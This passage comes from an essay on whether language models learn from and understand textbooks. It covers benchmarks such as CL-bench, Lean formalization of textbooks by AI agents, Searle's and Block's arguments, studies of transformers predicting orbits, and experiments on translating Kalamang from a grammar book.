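Another question asked for the pH of a phenol solution and whether the value was acceptable. Phenol is a very weak acid, and the question gave its acid constant as 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and its concentration as 10⁻⁵ moles per litre. The usual shortcut takes the square root of the product of these two numbers, which gives a hydrogen-ion concentration of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ and a pH of 7.4. A student who understands the chapter sees that this must be wrong, because a pH above 7 is alkaline and dissolving an acid in pure water can't make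 it alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that water supplies, and including them brings the pH down to about 6.97. The Halo systems could apply the chapter's formulas but could not explain why this one gave a wrong answer.

The pilot's main limitation is that people did all the reading. They translated the chemistry into formal language, then spent two weeks translating the exam questions. A committee checked that they hadn't added hints before the questions went to the systems. By Feigenbaum's measure, human intervention was a hundred percent. The pilot therefore tested whether machines could reason from a textbook that people had understood for them. It also cost about $10,000 a page, according to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*. The next system, AURA, reduced the need for engineers by letting experts in physics, chemistry and biology write the knowledge base themselves,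 but people still did the reading.

### Two ways to give a model a book

Language models removed this limitation because they take in ordinary prose. In *Perhaps PTLMs Should Go to School* (2021), Ciosici, Cecil and colleagues tested T5, a Google language model, on two introductory college textbooks, *American Government* and *U.S. History*. They turned the books' review questions into hundreds of true-or-false statements, half of them true, so guessing would score about 50%. T5 scored about 50% before it had the books. The researchers then supplied the books in two ways.

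One way was to train the model further on the book. As in its original training, the model adjusts its parameters to get better at predicting the text, which for T5 means filling in stretches that have been blanked out. It then takes the exam without the book. T5 scored 56% this way.

The other way was retrieval, in which T5 received one paragraph from the book along with each statement and its parameters stayed unchanged. This brought the score to about 60%.

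Both gains are small. On a test of 300 such statements, someone guessing would score between about 44% and 56% nineteen times in twenty, so the gain from training could be little more than luck. Ciosici and colleagues concluded that T5 may not have "understood" the textbook, or may have misunderstood the questions. The second explanation deserves more weight than it might seem to, because T5 had already trained on a large sample of the web, which must have covered a good deal of American history. A starting score no better than guessing therefore suggests that it had trouble with the task itself. A current model, by contrast, would probably know most of the answers already, leaving little for the books to add.

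The choice between the two methods affects what a good result means. Further training is slow and expensive, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. Putting the text in the context window works immediately and avoids these problems, but the model keeps nothing when the conversation ends. A student who could do chemistry only with the book open would understand some chemistry, but we would hesitate to say that the student had learned it. Training is closer to what Feigenbaum meant by educating a machine. Most current tests still use the context window because it lets an examiner try many books on the same unchanged model.

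### CL-bench

To test a current model this way, an examiner needs a text whose contents the model did not learn in training. Some researchers have used a grammar of Kalamang, a language that hardly appears online. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write or adapt 500 texts for a benchmark called CL-bench (CL stands for context learning). The texts average about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a textbook chapter, and the longest is about six times the average. They come with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 rubric items, each a yes-or-no question about the answer.

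The experts kept the material new in three ways. They invented some of it, such as the laws and past court cases of a fictional country. They altered real material, for example by changing a scientific definition, so that a model relying on memory would answer incorrectly. They took the rest from very recent or obscure sources, such as manuals for new products. Each text and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work, for a total of about 10,000 hours.

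| Category | What the model has to learn from | Tasks | GPT-5.1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Specialist knowledge, such as a fictional legal system or a new financial instrument | 663 | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | Rules of a new game, programming language or branch of mathematics | 566 | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | Manuals and workflows | 471 | 23.8% |
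| Empirical discovery and simulation | Experimental data or a simulated environment | 199 | 18.1% |

In the first round of results, published in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, 23.7%, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. When Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a random 1,000 of the tasks without their texts, it solved 0.9%. The gain from having the text was therefore about 23 percentage points, nearly all of the model's score.

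One task gives a long table of an electron's positions in a magnetic field at a series of moments and asks at what angle to the field the electron entered. A magnetic field pushes an electron sideways, so the electron circles around the field's direction while moving along it at a steady speed. In the table, z grows by the same amount at every step while x and y swing back and forth, so the field must point along z. In the first step, which lasts 1.43 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, the electron moves 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ metres along z, a speed of 8.91 million metres per second. Its speed across the field, calculated from x and y together, is 4.54 million metres per second. The tangent of the angle is therefore 4.54/8.91, which gives an angle of 27.0 degrees.

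The rubric for this task has 13 items. Seven cover the method and the intermediate speeds. The others require a final answer of 27.0 degrees, three significant figures, working, the direction of the field with a reason, the units of the columns, and equations in a particular typesetting format. GPT-5.2 got the angle right but didn't explain why the field should point along z or state the units. A model has to satisfy every item to pass, so it received no credit for the task.

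The missing reason matters because working out the field's direction from the table is the main inference in the problem. The missing units matter much less, since the angle depends only on the ratio of two speeds and would be the same in metres or miles. A score that treats these faults alike measures whether an answer is complete enough for professional use, but it understates how often a model has followed the text. As with GDP.pdf, a model can meet most of the items and still score low.

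This task also slightly weakens the check in which models attempt the tasks without the texts. Nobody could find the angle without the table, so a score near zero is guaranteed. The physics is in ordinary textbooks, though, and a model that solves the task has applied old knowledge to new numbers. The check shows that the tasks depend on their texts, but not that models learned anything general from them. The invented laws and games are better evidence of such learning.

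Even so, some of the failures look like failures of understanding. In one task, based on a manual for a fleet of delivery drones, a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to skip the safety checks using a made-up command. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the command wasn't in the manual. But the safe alternative it offered left out the compulsory request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in which drone should fly where. A model can spot a missing command by searching the manual, but it needs some grasp of how the commands depend on one another to write a procedure that would work.

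The results on law support the same conclusion. The models all solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying explicit provisions, but they did substantially worse when they had to advise on a messy case, weighing evidence and identifying the relevant parties. Scores also fell as texts grew longer. Most models solved 25 to 35% of tasks with texts under 4,000 tokens but only 5 to 10% with texts over 32,000.

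CL-bench has no human baseline, so it's hard to say how bad 23.7% is. The experts who wrote the texts can't take the test fairly, and other people may lack the background. Dou and colleagues suggest giving novices a fixed time to study each text, which would be well worth doing. I expect many careful people would also fail under this scoring rule.

Scores were only slightly higher by mid-2026. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* lists 20.5% for MiniMax M3 in June, and Wizwand's *CL-Bench*, which collects published results, has a best score of about 26%. We can't infer from either figure how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

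### Turning a textbook into computer-checked proofs

Mathematics offers a way to test reading without a rubric or a model judge. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, so a system can't pass by writing fluent prose that might impress a human examiner. Textbook proofs skip steps that the author expects readers to fill in, and a system that translates a book into Lean has to fill them in itself.

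In 2026 AI systems did this for whole books. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes how about 30,000 Claude Opus 4.5 agents translated a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, within a week. The agents divided the work and reviewed one another's contributions. They produced 130,000 lines of Lean covering the book's 340 main definitions and theorems, with every theorem proved. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes an earlier, less expensive project that translated much of a standard topology textbook, with most of the work costing about $100 in subscription fees.

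This is very close to the machine Feigenbaum asked for, which reads a text and turns it into symbolic structures. The combinatorics book cost about $200 a page, a fiftieth of what the Halo pilot had paid people to do the encoding. Gloeckle and colleagues adjusted the agents' instructions during the run and sometimes steered them towards unsolved problems. They deliberately didn't study the proofs, and they describe their input as negligible.

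However, as *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) explains in its account of translating a probability textbook, Lean checks whether a proof is valid but not whether the statement being proved is the one in the book. An agent that misreads a definition can still prove valid theorems about something other than what the book defines.

*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes the translation of a logic textbook into Lean. In the book, you can prove that something is true of everything by proving it for one object, provided that you have assumed nothing special about that object. The first translation left out this condition and another like it. Lean accepted the faulty rule because it lets people define any rules they like. But with that rule, someone who assumed that a particular number was even could conclude that every number is even. Experts spent about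 six person-months correcting the translation and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems, which is three times what Feigenbaum would have allowed.

Agents in the combinatorics project made similar mistakes. The book spends five pages, with worked examples and drawings, defining a procedure that rearranges a grid of numbers to swap the counts of two neighbouring numbers. Agents defined it twice, for different proofs, and got it wrong both times. One version ignored the rule for deciding which entries to change, and the other applied the rule but picked some entries from the wrong end of the row. Other agents then proved what they could from the faulty definitions. When a definition made a statement false, they recorded a counterexample and moved on.

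Finding the counterexample took mathematical skill, but a student who had understood those five pages would have gone back to them and seen that the definition was wrong. The instructions may be partly to blame, because they pushed the agents to make progress on their own small tasks. The researchers checked only a sample of the final statements against the book, so they may have made few corrections partly because they checked less than the logic team did.

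There are two further reasons not to treat the combinatorics translation as a textbook test. First, much of the mathematics was probably in the model's training data, and no agent tried to prove the same theorems without the book. Gloeckle and colleagues chose a book with little overlap with Lean's existing library and cut off internet access, but they did this to keep the agents from copying finished code. Second, the project, though the most thorough machine reading of a textbook to date, left out the exercises, the part that Reddy asked about. When four of the original targets turned out to be exercises, the researchers removed them because the project was testing translation, not problem solving.

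It should be possible to test a machine's understanding of a textbook with the book's own exercises. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean-GAP*, translated 430 problems from *Abstract Algebra*, a graduate textbook by Dummit and Foote, into Lean, a proof-checking program that could then mark a machine's solutions. They found that checking the translations against the originals was the hardest part and still needed careful people. Dummit and Foote's book is a poor choice for testing whether a machine can learn from reading, because students have been posting solutions to its exercises for years. A better test would use a new book whose exercises have no published solutions, and would give the same exercises to a second copy of the model that hadn't read the book.

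## The case that answers alone cannot establish understanding

Suppose a model reads a new textbook, solves exercises with unpublished answers, and satisfies an expert who questions it for an hour. A sceptic can accept every mark and still deny that the model understands the subject, because the examiner has seen only the answers, not how the model arrived at them. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block made the best-known arguments for this position in 1980 and 1981. Each imagined an examinee that gives excellent answers without understanding anything. Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Block concluded only that some ways of producing good answers don't amount to thinking, which leaves room for machines that do think.

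### Searle's rule book

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in response to software that took what amounts to an open-book test. Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written programs that read a short story and answered questions about what it left unsaid. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If you ask people whether he ate it, they say no. Programs like Schank's gave the same answer, using a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

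Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a room with some Chinese texts. He can't read them, and doesn't know that they are a description of restaurants, a story and some questions. He follows a rule book in English to choose which characters to write in response to others, going only by their shapes. With practice, his answers become as good as a native Chinese speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English equally well. An examiner would give both sets of answers full marks, but Searle understands only the English ones.

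There are two books in this room. One is the story, which the examiner supplied. The other is the rule book, which stands for the program. In a shorter version from 1999, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes, Searle calls it "a book of instructions". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever program a computer runs, a person could in principle carry out the same steps by hand and give the same answers.
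2. The person could do this in Chinese without understanding any Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
4. Therefore running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

Searle thought that machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, and that anything with the same causal powers could understand too. He also accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood English better than French and French better than German. But he put the computer's understanding at zero, the same as an adding machine's.

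Searle worked hardest to answer a reply he associated with Berkeley. It holds that the person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese text, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do every calculation in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say that he would then contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the two are nothing alike, because he knows that the stories are about restaurants when he reads them in English, but in Chinese he would know only which squiggle comes after which.

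Searle's answer to the systems reply is weaker than he thought. It assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of the person can. But the visual system works out distances from the small differences between what the two eyes see, even in people who know no geometry. Searle also objects, fairly, though, that defenders of the systems reply have no evidence that the system understands except its good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

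The second premise also seems more obvious than it is, because we picture a rule book that a person could use. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A person doing one operation a second, nonstop, would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. Our intuition about what someone with a rule book would understand is a poor guide to a process like that, but this doesn't show that the process involves understanding.

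If Searle is right, no examination can establish that a program understands, and looking inside the computer won't help either, because the examiner will only find more of the program. His argument therefore can't be used to design a better test.

### Block's table of conversations

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) examines the idea that a system is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason, if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. This standard is stricter than passing a test, because the system must also be able to respond sensibly to all the questions the examiner could have asked but didn't.

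To show that even this isn't enough, Block described a machine that replies by looking up stored conversations. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers lists them and keeps those in which one party's replies all make sense. The team might keep the replies consistent by choosing those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When an examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When the examiner types again, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block judged that it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

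Block used the example of a pun to explain why his argument does not rule out every computer, even though people program them all. If the table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun and put it there. If programmers instead build a machine that can learn and solve problems in general, its later puns are its own, much as a child's puns are not its parents'. Block also allowed that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent. He ruled out only machines that echo somebody else's thinking. Similarly, a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other, will seem brilliant to both without knowing anything about chess.

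It is much harder to say which other processes to rule out. Block thought the table lacked a certain "richness" of processing but admitted he couldn't say much about what that was. He also suggested that a computer which reproduced your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body would arguably not be intelligent. He raised a similar doubt about a robot that worked out what to do from a description of your psychology, though he later said this doubt went too far. Another philosopher argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the table machine's lack of intelligence is shown by the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not by its inner workings. Most readers have accepted at least Block's central point that a table of other people's answers doesn't understand the answers.

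### How large the table would have to be

The earlier estimate for an oral examination, with twenty sensible questions at each of ten turns, gave about ten trillion conversations. A table of that size could exist, since at 100 characters a reply it would take up about a petabyte, which fits on a few dozen large hard drives. But every further turn multiplies the size by twenty. A table for forty turns would need about 10⁵² replies, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

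An examiner can also choose from far more than twenty questions. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and assumed, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. The machine must store only one reply to each thing the examiner says, so only the examiner's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but that still requires 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

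Block didn't think this mattered, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and for that purpose the machine only has to be conceivable. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber thought it mattered a great deal to anyone who wants to use a test as evidence. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he calculated how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover.

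English carries about five bits of information per word, so each extra word from the examiner multiplies the number of possibilities by about 2⁵, or 32. Shieber assumed that the table could store one bit in every volume of the smallest size that physics allows, throughout the observable universe. This gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. The table runs out of room after n words, where 32ⁿ = 10²⁰⁰, so n is about 133. At 200 words a minute, the examiner reaches that limit in 40 seconds. Even if Shieber had underestimated the universe's capacity by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would run out of room after about 800 words, or four minutes.

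The limit is shorter still for a machine that has to answer promptly, because a store as wide as the universe would take billions of years to send back a reply. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) accounted for signal travel time and lowered the limit to 27 seconds. For a ball of storage with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit was 5.6 seconds, or about nineteen words.

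By the same calculation, a language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, enough for a complete table covering about nine words of questioning, so no current model can be Block's machine. Pruss (2024) suggests limiting a machine's memory in the Turing test to within about a factor of ten of a human's, to rule out such a table.

But a machine doesn't need a complete table if its builder knows the examiner's questions in advance, because the answers to one examination fit on a few pages. Shieber's argument therefore also requires the examiner to draw questions at random from everything that anyone could ask. If a machine can sensibly handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it handles more than 75% of k random ones is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A table covering half of all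 conversations would be just as impossible to build as the full one, so a machine that passes must be doing something other than looking up its answers.

Shieber accepts Block's point that passing a test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He claims only that the table is not a serious explanation for passing a long enough test. Block's answer is that anyone who says a system is intelligent if it answers well without an enormous table has added a condition about the inside of the system, which is what Block was arguing for. Block is right about that, but physics guarantees that the condition is met, so an examiner doesn't have to open the machine to check it.

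### What a real system could store

Real examiners ask the standard questions in their subject rather than choosing at random from everything anyone could say. Suppose first-year mechanics has 10,000 standard questions, each with twenty likely follow-ups, and each of those with twenty more. That makes about 4.2 million answers. At 100 words each, they would take up about 2.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

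Block anticipated a machine of this kind. People in a long conversation misread questions, lose interest and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people could combine a fairly small table with some tricks. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program from the 1960s, which picked out words such as "father" and replied with a stock question about them. A language model can do much more. Its training data may include a thousand versions of the question about a weight on a spring, and it may be able to put new numbers into a familiar solution or reword a familiar explanation. Shieber's calculation doesn't rule this out, because near-copies of likely answers take up very little space.

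Shieber himself warns about what engineers call a cooked demo, in which the questioner keeps to topics that the machine can handle. The transcript looks excellent to everyone else, but it is not evidence of the machine's general ability. An examiner can accidentally produce the same effect by asking good, conventional questions. Unusual questions and newly written chapters offer some protection, but it is still hard to know how close a question is to something in the trillions of words a model was trained on.

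People who regard understanding as an ability reply that sceptics are asking for something we never ask of students. Barman and colleagues point out that even in a test of plain knowledge, the examiner sees only an ability to answer, never a belief in someone's head. According to Shieber, sceptics treat intelligence like a cold. Peter can cough and stay in bed without being ill, because being ill requires a germ. Shieber says their opponents treat it like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted with you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say he is only pretending to be fluent.

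The comparison with Italian is a good one, but it doesn't show that mechanisms are irrelevant. If Pietro turned out to have an earpiece through which a friend was dictating every sentence, we would no longer call him fluent. Schools also care how students produce their answers, which is why they ban phones, check identities and keep the paper secret. They don't need to look inside students' heads because they already know roughly what human minds can do, and that nobody can memorise four million answers. A defender of the ability account can rightly say that more testing would have exposed Pietro, because he would fail in a room with no signal. But someone would have to suspect an earpiece before thinking of that test.

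### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

For those who side with Block, better evidence would show what a model has learned that lets it answer, and ideally that it works from the same quantities and laws as an expert. This would not persuade Searle, for whom a representation of force inside a computer is just more symbols. Orbits are a good place to look for such evidence because there are two well-known ways to predict them. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers falling apples and tides.

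Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It learned to predict the next position in each sequence. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. It would have earned nearly full marks on a test that asked only where the planets would go next.

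The researchers then tested what the model had learned by giving it small new tasks. They reasoned that a scientist who knows Newton's laws can generalise correctly from a few observations, because the laws rule out most wrong generalisations. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the right output depended only on masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities in Newton's theory. They briefly retrained a copy of the model on each dataset and looked at its predictions for new cases. The copies often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

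Next they tested force directly. They retrained the model on the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits and had it predict the force at the rest. Its predictions were poor. The task was possible, because a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did well from the same small sample.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran it on the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three left out distance. One of these made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so doubling a planet's distance from its sun would not change the pull, which should fall to a quarter of its strength. When they ran the program on the simple method's predictions, it found Newton's law every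 time.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the model couldn't have learned it from watching planets move. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues included two force values from each test system in the retraining data. Since the masses don't change, a model that knew the law could have used either value to work out the product of the masses, then used the distance to calculate the other forces. The strange formulas are probably just the best fit a search program could find for predictions that follow no simple law, rather than laws the model uses. That still counts against the claim that the model had discovered gravity.

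Similar experiments with the board game Othello suggest how good answers can come from partial understanding. Researchers trained models on lists of moves, and around 90% of the models' top-ranked moves were legal. When they retrained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but in a way that left the same moves legal. It had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, which was all its original training required.

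Vafa and colleagues chose not to read the model's internal activity because, they argued, a researcher may find information there that the model doesn't use. Their evidence is still behavioural, but it comes from how the model learns a new task rather than how well it does the one it was trained for. This amounts to a second exam, which a system that had only the answers to the first would probably fail.

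### A small change that brought out the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, returned to the orbit problem and got a very different result. They first looked for the cause of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. The model started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues could recover positions from the model's internal codes for the bins with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents positions this poorly can't work out distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

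The researchers therefore gave a new model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the model to recover from its errors. They also varied how many past positions the model could use.

The researchers used linear probes to find out what each model had represented. A probe looks for a weighted sum of the network's internal activity that matches some quantity, such as the force. When the model could see only the last two positions, a probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, which suggests the network had represented something like Newton's force. When it could see 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, so this network had something closer to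 Kepler's ellipse. The network that saw 100 positions also made the better predictions, so an examiner who was looking for Newton's force and judged only by the accuracy of the answers would have picked the wrong network.

There is a reason why two positions bring out the force. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δt)²

The network already has the current and previous positions, so it only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. This makes the result slightly less impressive, because a probe that can read both positions and the network's prediction can get the acceleration by subtraction, whether or not the network used it. A more convincing experiment would change the supposed force inside the network and check that the predicted path changes to match.

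Even so, the study shows that Vafa and colleagues' result does not apply to all transformers. Changing how the model received its data, and how much of it the model could access, was enough to produce a different kind of solution. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler version of the problem, with one time interval instead of the earlier study's two. To find out what another model had learned about orbits, an examiner would have to test that model.

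### Whether internal evidence can replace an examination

It can't yet, partly because both teams knew what to look for. They could search for force because Newton had already found it, and each team lists this dependence as a limitation of its method. Nobody has a formula for what a historian understands about the causes of a war, so a probe would have nothing definite to match. The researchers also had complete access to small models that only predicted orbits, while outside examiners of the leading commercial models usually see only what the models write.

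Finding the right quantity inside a network doesn't establish understanding either. Liu and colleagues' short-view network may compute the force almost perfectly, but it can't explain why planets stay in orbit or what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. (A planet on a circular orbit would barely escape.) Somebody has to question a system to find out whether it can explain such things.

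Internal evidence is most useful when an examiner has good answers but suspects that they are near-copies. In the Othello experiments, the models that generalised more in line with the true board also did better at learning new tasks about it, such as working out which player had more pieces. Such evidence can therefore help predict how a model will do on new questions, and can suggest which questions to set. If a probe finds a planet's elliptical orbit in a model but no trace of the force, the examiner should ask about the force rather than the planet's next position.

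## Does the score come from the book or from earlier knowledge?

Suppose a model with a chemistry textbook in its context window answers 80% of the exercises correctly. It may have learned the chemistry in training and hardly needed the book. It may have found a worked example close to each exercise and put in the new numbers. Or it may have read the explanations and applied them to problems that no example covers. Supporters of textbook tests hope for the last of these, but the score alone cannot distinguish it from the other two.

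An examiner can tell whether a score comes from the book or from earlier knowledge by keeping the questions fixed and changing what the model gets to read. Suppose the model scores 80% with the book. If it scores 30% without the book, the book added 50 points. If it still scores 75%, it already knew most of the answers. Substituting another book on the same topic shows whether the model needed this particular text or just some account of the subject. Removing the section that an exercise comes from shows whether that section helped. Because the missing text may itself confuse the model, the examiner should also try removing the same amount of text from parts that don't matter for the exercise. The examiner can also supply only the worked examples or only the explanations.

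### When the model already knows the subject

Most textbooks cover material that also appears widely in a model's training data, so having the book can add almost nothing to a strong model's score. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 341 tasks from 24 advanced mathematics texts. The models had to write proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program. Every task included the theorem and the definitions needed to state it, already written in Lean. In one condition, the model also had the relevant part of the textbook, including the book's own proof in ordinary prose. Opus solved 204 tasks with the book and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without. The models opened the book in more than 93% of runs, so they weren't ignoring it.

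Opus solved six tasks only with the book and two only without it. Eight tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 29% of the time, so the book may have made no difference overall. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to how much mathematics the models already know. That is probably part of the reason, but they also found that the hard part of these tasks was building missing definitions and lemmas in Lean. A textbook written for people gives little help with that. The book did seem to matter on individual tasks. Opus proved Rouché's theorem, which is about counting the zeros of a function inside a loop, only when it could follow the book's route. On a problem about approximating matrices, it followed the book's argument and got stuck, but succeeded without the book by finding another approach.

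*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), a study of engineering software, found that requiring a model to read a relevant tutorial before setting up a simulation raised its success rate by 15.5 points on a test that used OpenFOAM, a fluid-simulation program whose conventions the model hadn't learned. The requirement added only 6.7 points on a test where the difficulty was working out the physical model, not remembering the program's syntax.

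A small gain doesn't show that a model can't learn from a book, because the model may have already known the contents or the book may have lacked what the model was missing.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of prior knowledge by testing models on Kalamang, a Papuan language. The models translated between English and Kalamang using a grammar book, a dictionary and some translated sentences. The translations were scored from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a correct one. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for translation into Kalamang. A model in the original study scored 45.8, and a linguist doing the same task scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole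 grammar, later scored 59.1. The model seemed to have learned a language by reading about it.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, pointed out that a grammar book contains both translated examples and explanations. One example is a Kalamang sentence that begins *bal se sor=at na* and means "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." Under each word the book prints a gloss, a label that gives its meaning or grammatical role: *bal* is "dog", *sor* is "fish", and *at* marks the object. An explanation might be a paragraph stating that an object takes the ending *at* and comes before the verb. Copying patterns from the examples is a much more ordinary ability than reading the explanation and applying the rule.

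The researchers separated the book's examples from the rest of the text by hand. The examples and the word pairs with their translations made up only 18% of the text. They then gave different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than 1.5 Pro, and had it translate 100 test sentences in each direction. Their scoring rule, chrF++, also counts matching words and pairs of words, so it partly reflects word order.

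| What the model received | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|
| No material | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list instead of the book | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary rather than its explanations. Across everything they tried, the score rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the material, and the whole book scored about what its vocabulary would predict. When they laid out the same examples clearly with their glosses, the score into Kalamang rose to 33.7, only 0.7 below the whole book. They also trained a small translation program on just the example sentences, without the explanations,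 and it scored 34.2 into Kalamang but only 28.6 into English. They concluded that there was no evidence that the model could use grammatical explanations effectively for translation.

The explanations alone doubled the score for translating into Kalamang, from 11.0 to 22.6. But replacing each word with its dictionary entry, ignoring grammar, scored 18.9, and a word list did better than the explanations in both directions. The explanations also mention many Kalamang words, so most of their benefit probably came from vocabulary too.

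The study may underestimate what the model got from the grammar, for two reasons. First, chrF++ takes off little for the mistakes that grammar would prevent, because a translation with all the right words but a missing object ending still shares most of its letters with the correct answer. Second, glosses are themselves a compressed kind of grammar, and adding them to the plain sentence pairs raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7. That gain could again come from vocabulary, since a gloss also translates each word, but examples and explanations are less separate than they appear in the table.

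Aycock and colleagues also tried tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In one, the model saw two Kalamang sentences, one genuine and one with its words swapped or shuffled, and had to pick the genuine one. In another, it had to write the glosses. For these tasks, they replaced the book's explanations with a list of the language's grammatical features, such as word order, from a linguistic database. The list and the examples together gave the best results, up to eight points better than the whole book at picking the genuine sentence. In glossing, the model labelled 46.1% of word parts correctly, compared with 40.1% with the whole book.

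They take this as evidence that models can use grammar when it comes in a suitable form and the task calls for it. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most of the improvement came from leaving out the explanations. The list added only 0.7 points to the 45.4% that the examples alone reached in glossing, and at most three points in picking the genuine sentence.

The study is narrow in other ways. Its main results come from one small 2024 model and 100 sentences in each direction. The grammar's author was describing the language for linguists, not teaching it to beginners, and the book has no exercises. Aycock and colleagues say their results don't show that language models can't understand books in general.

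### Later tests of learning from explanations

In several later studies, examples also helped translation more than explanations did. Shaw and colleagues report that Hus and Anastasopoulos repeated the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo in 16 languages, and in all but three cases the model did better with only the dictionary and example sentences than when it also had the full book. Shaw and colleagues' own study was on Kanuri, a language of about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa with few digital resources, and native speakers helped judge the translations. Example sentences were again the most useful material, and the grammar by itself was better than nothing but not enough.

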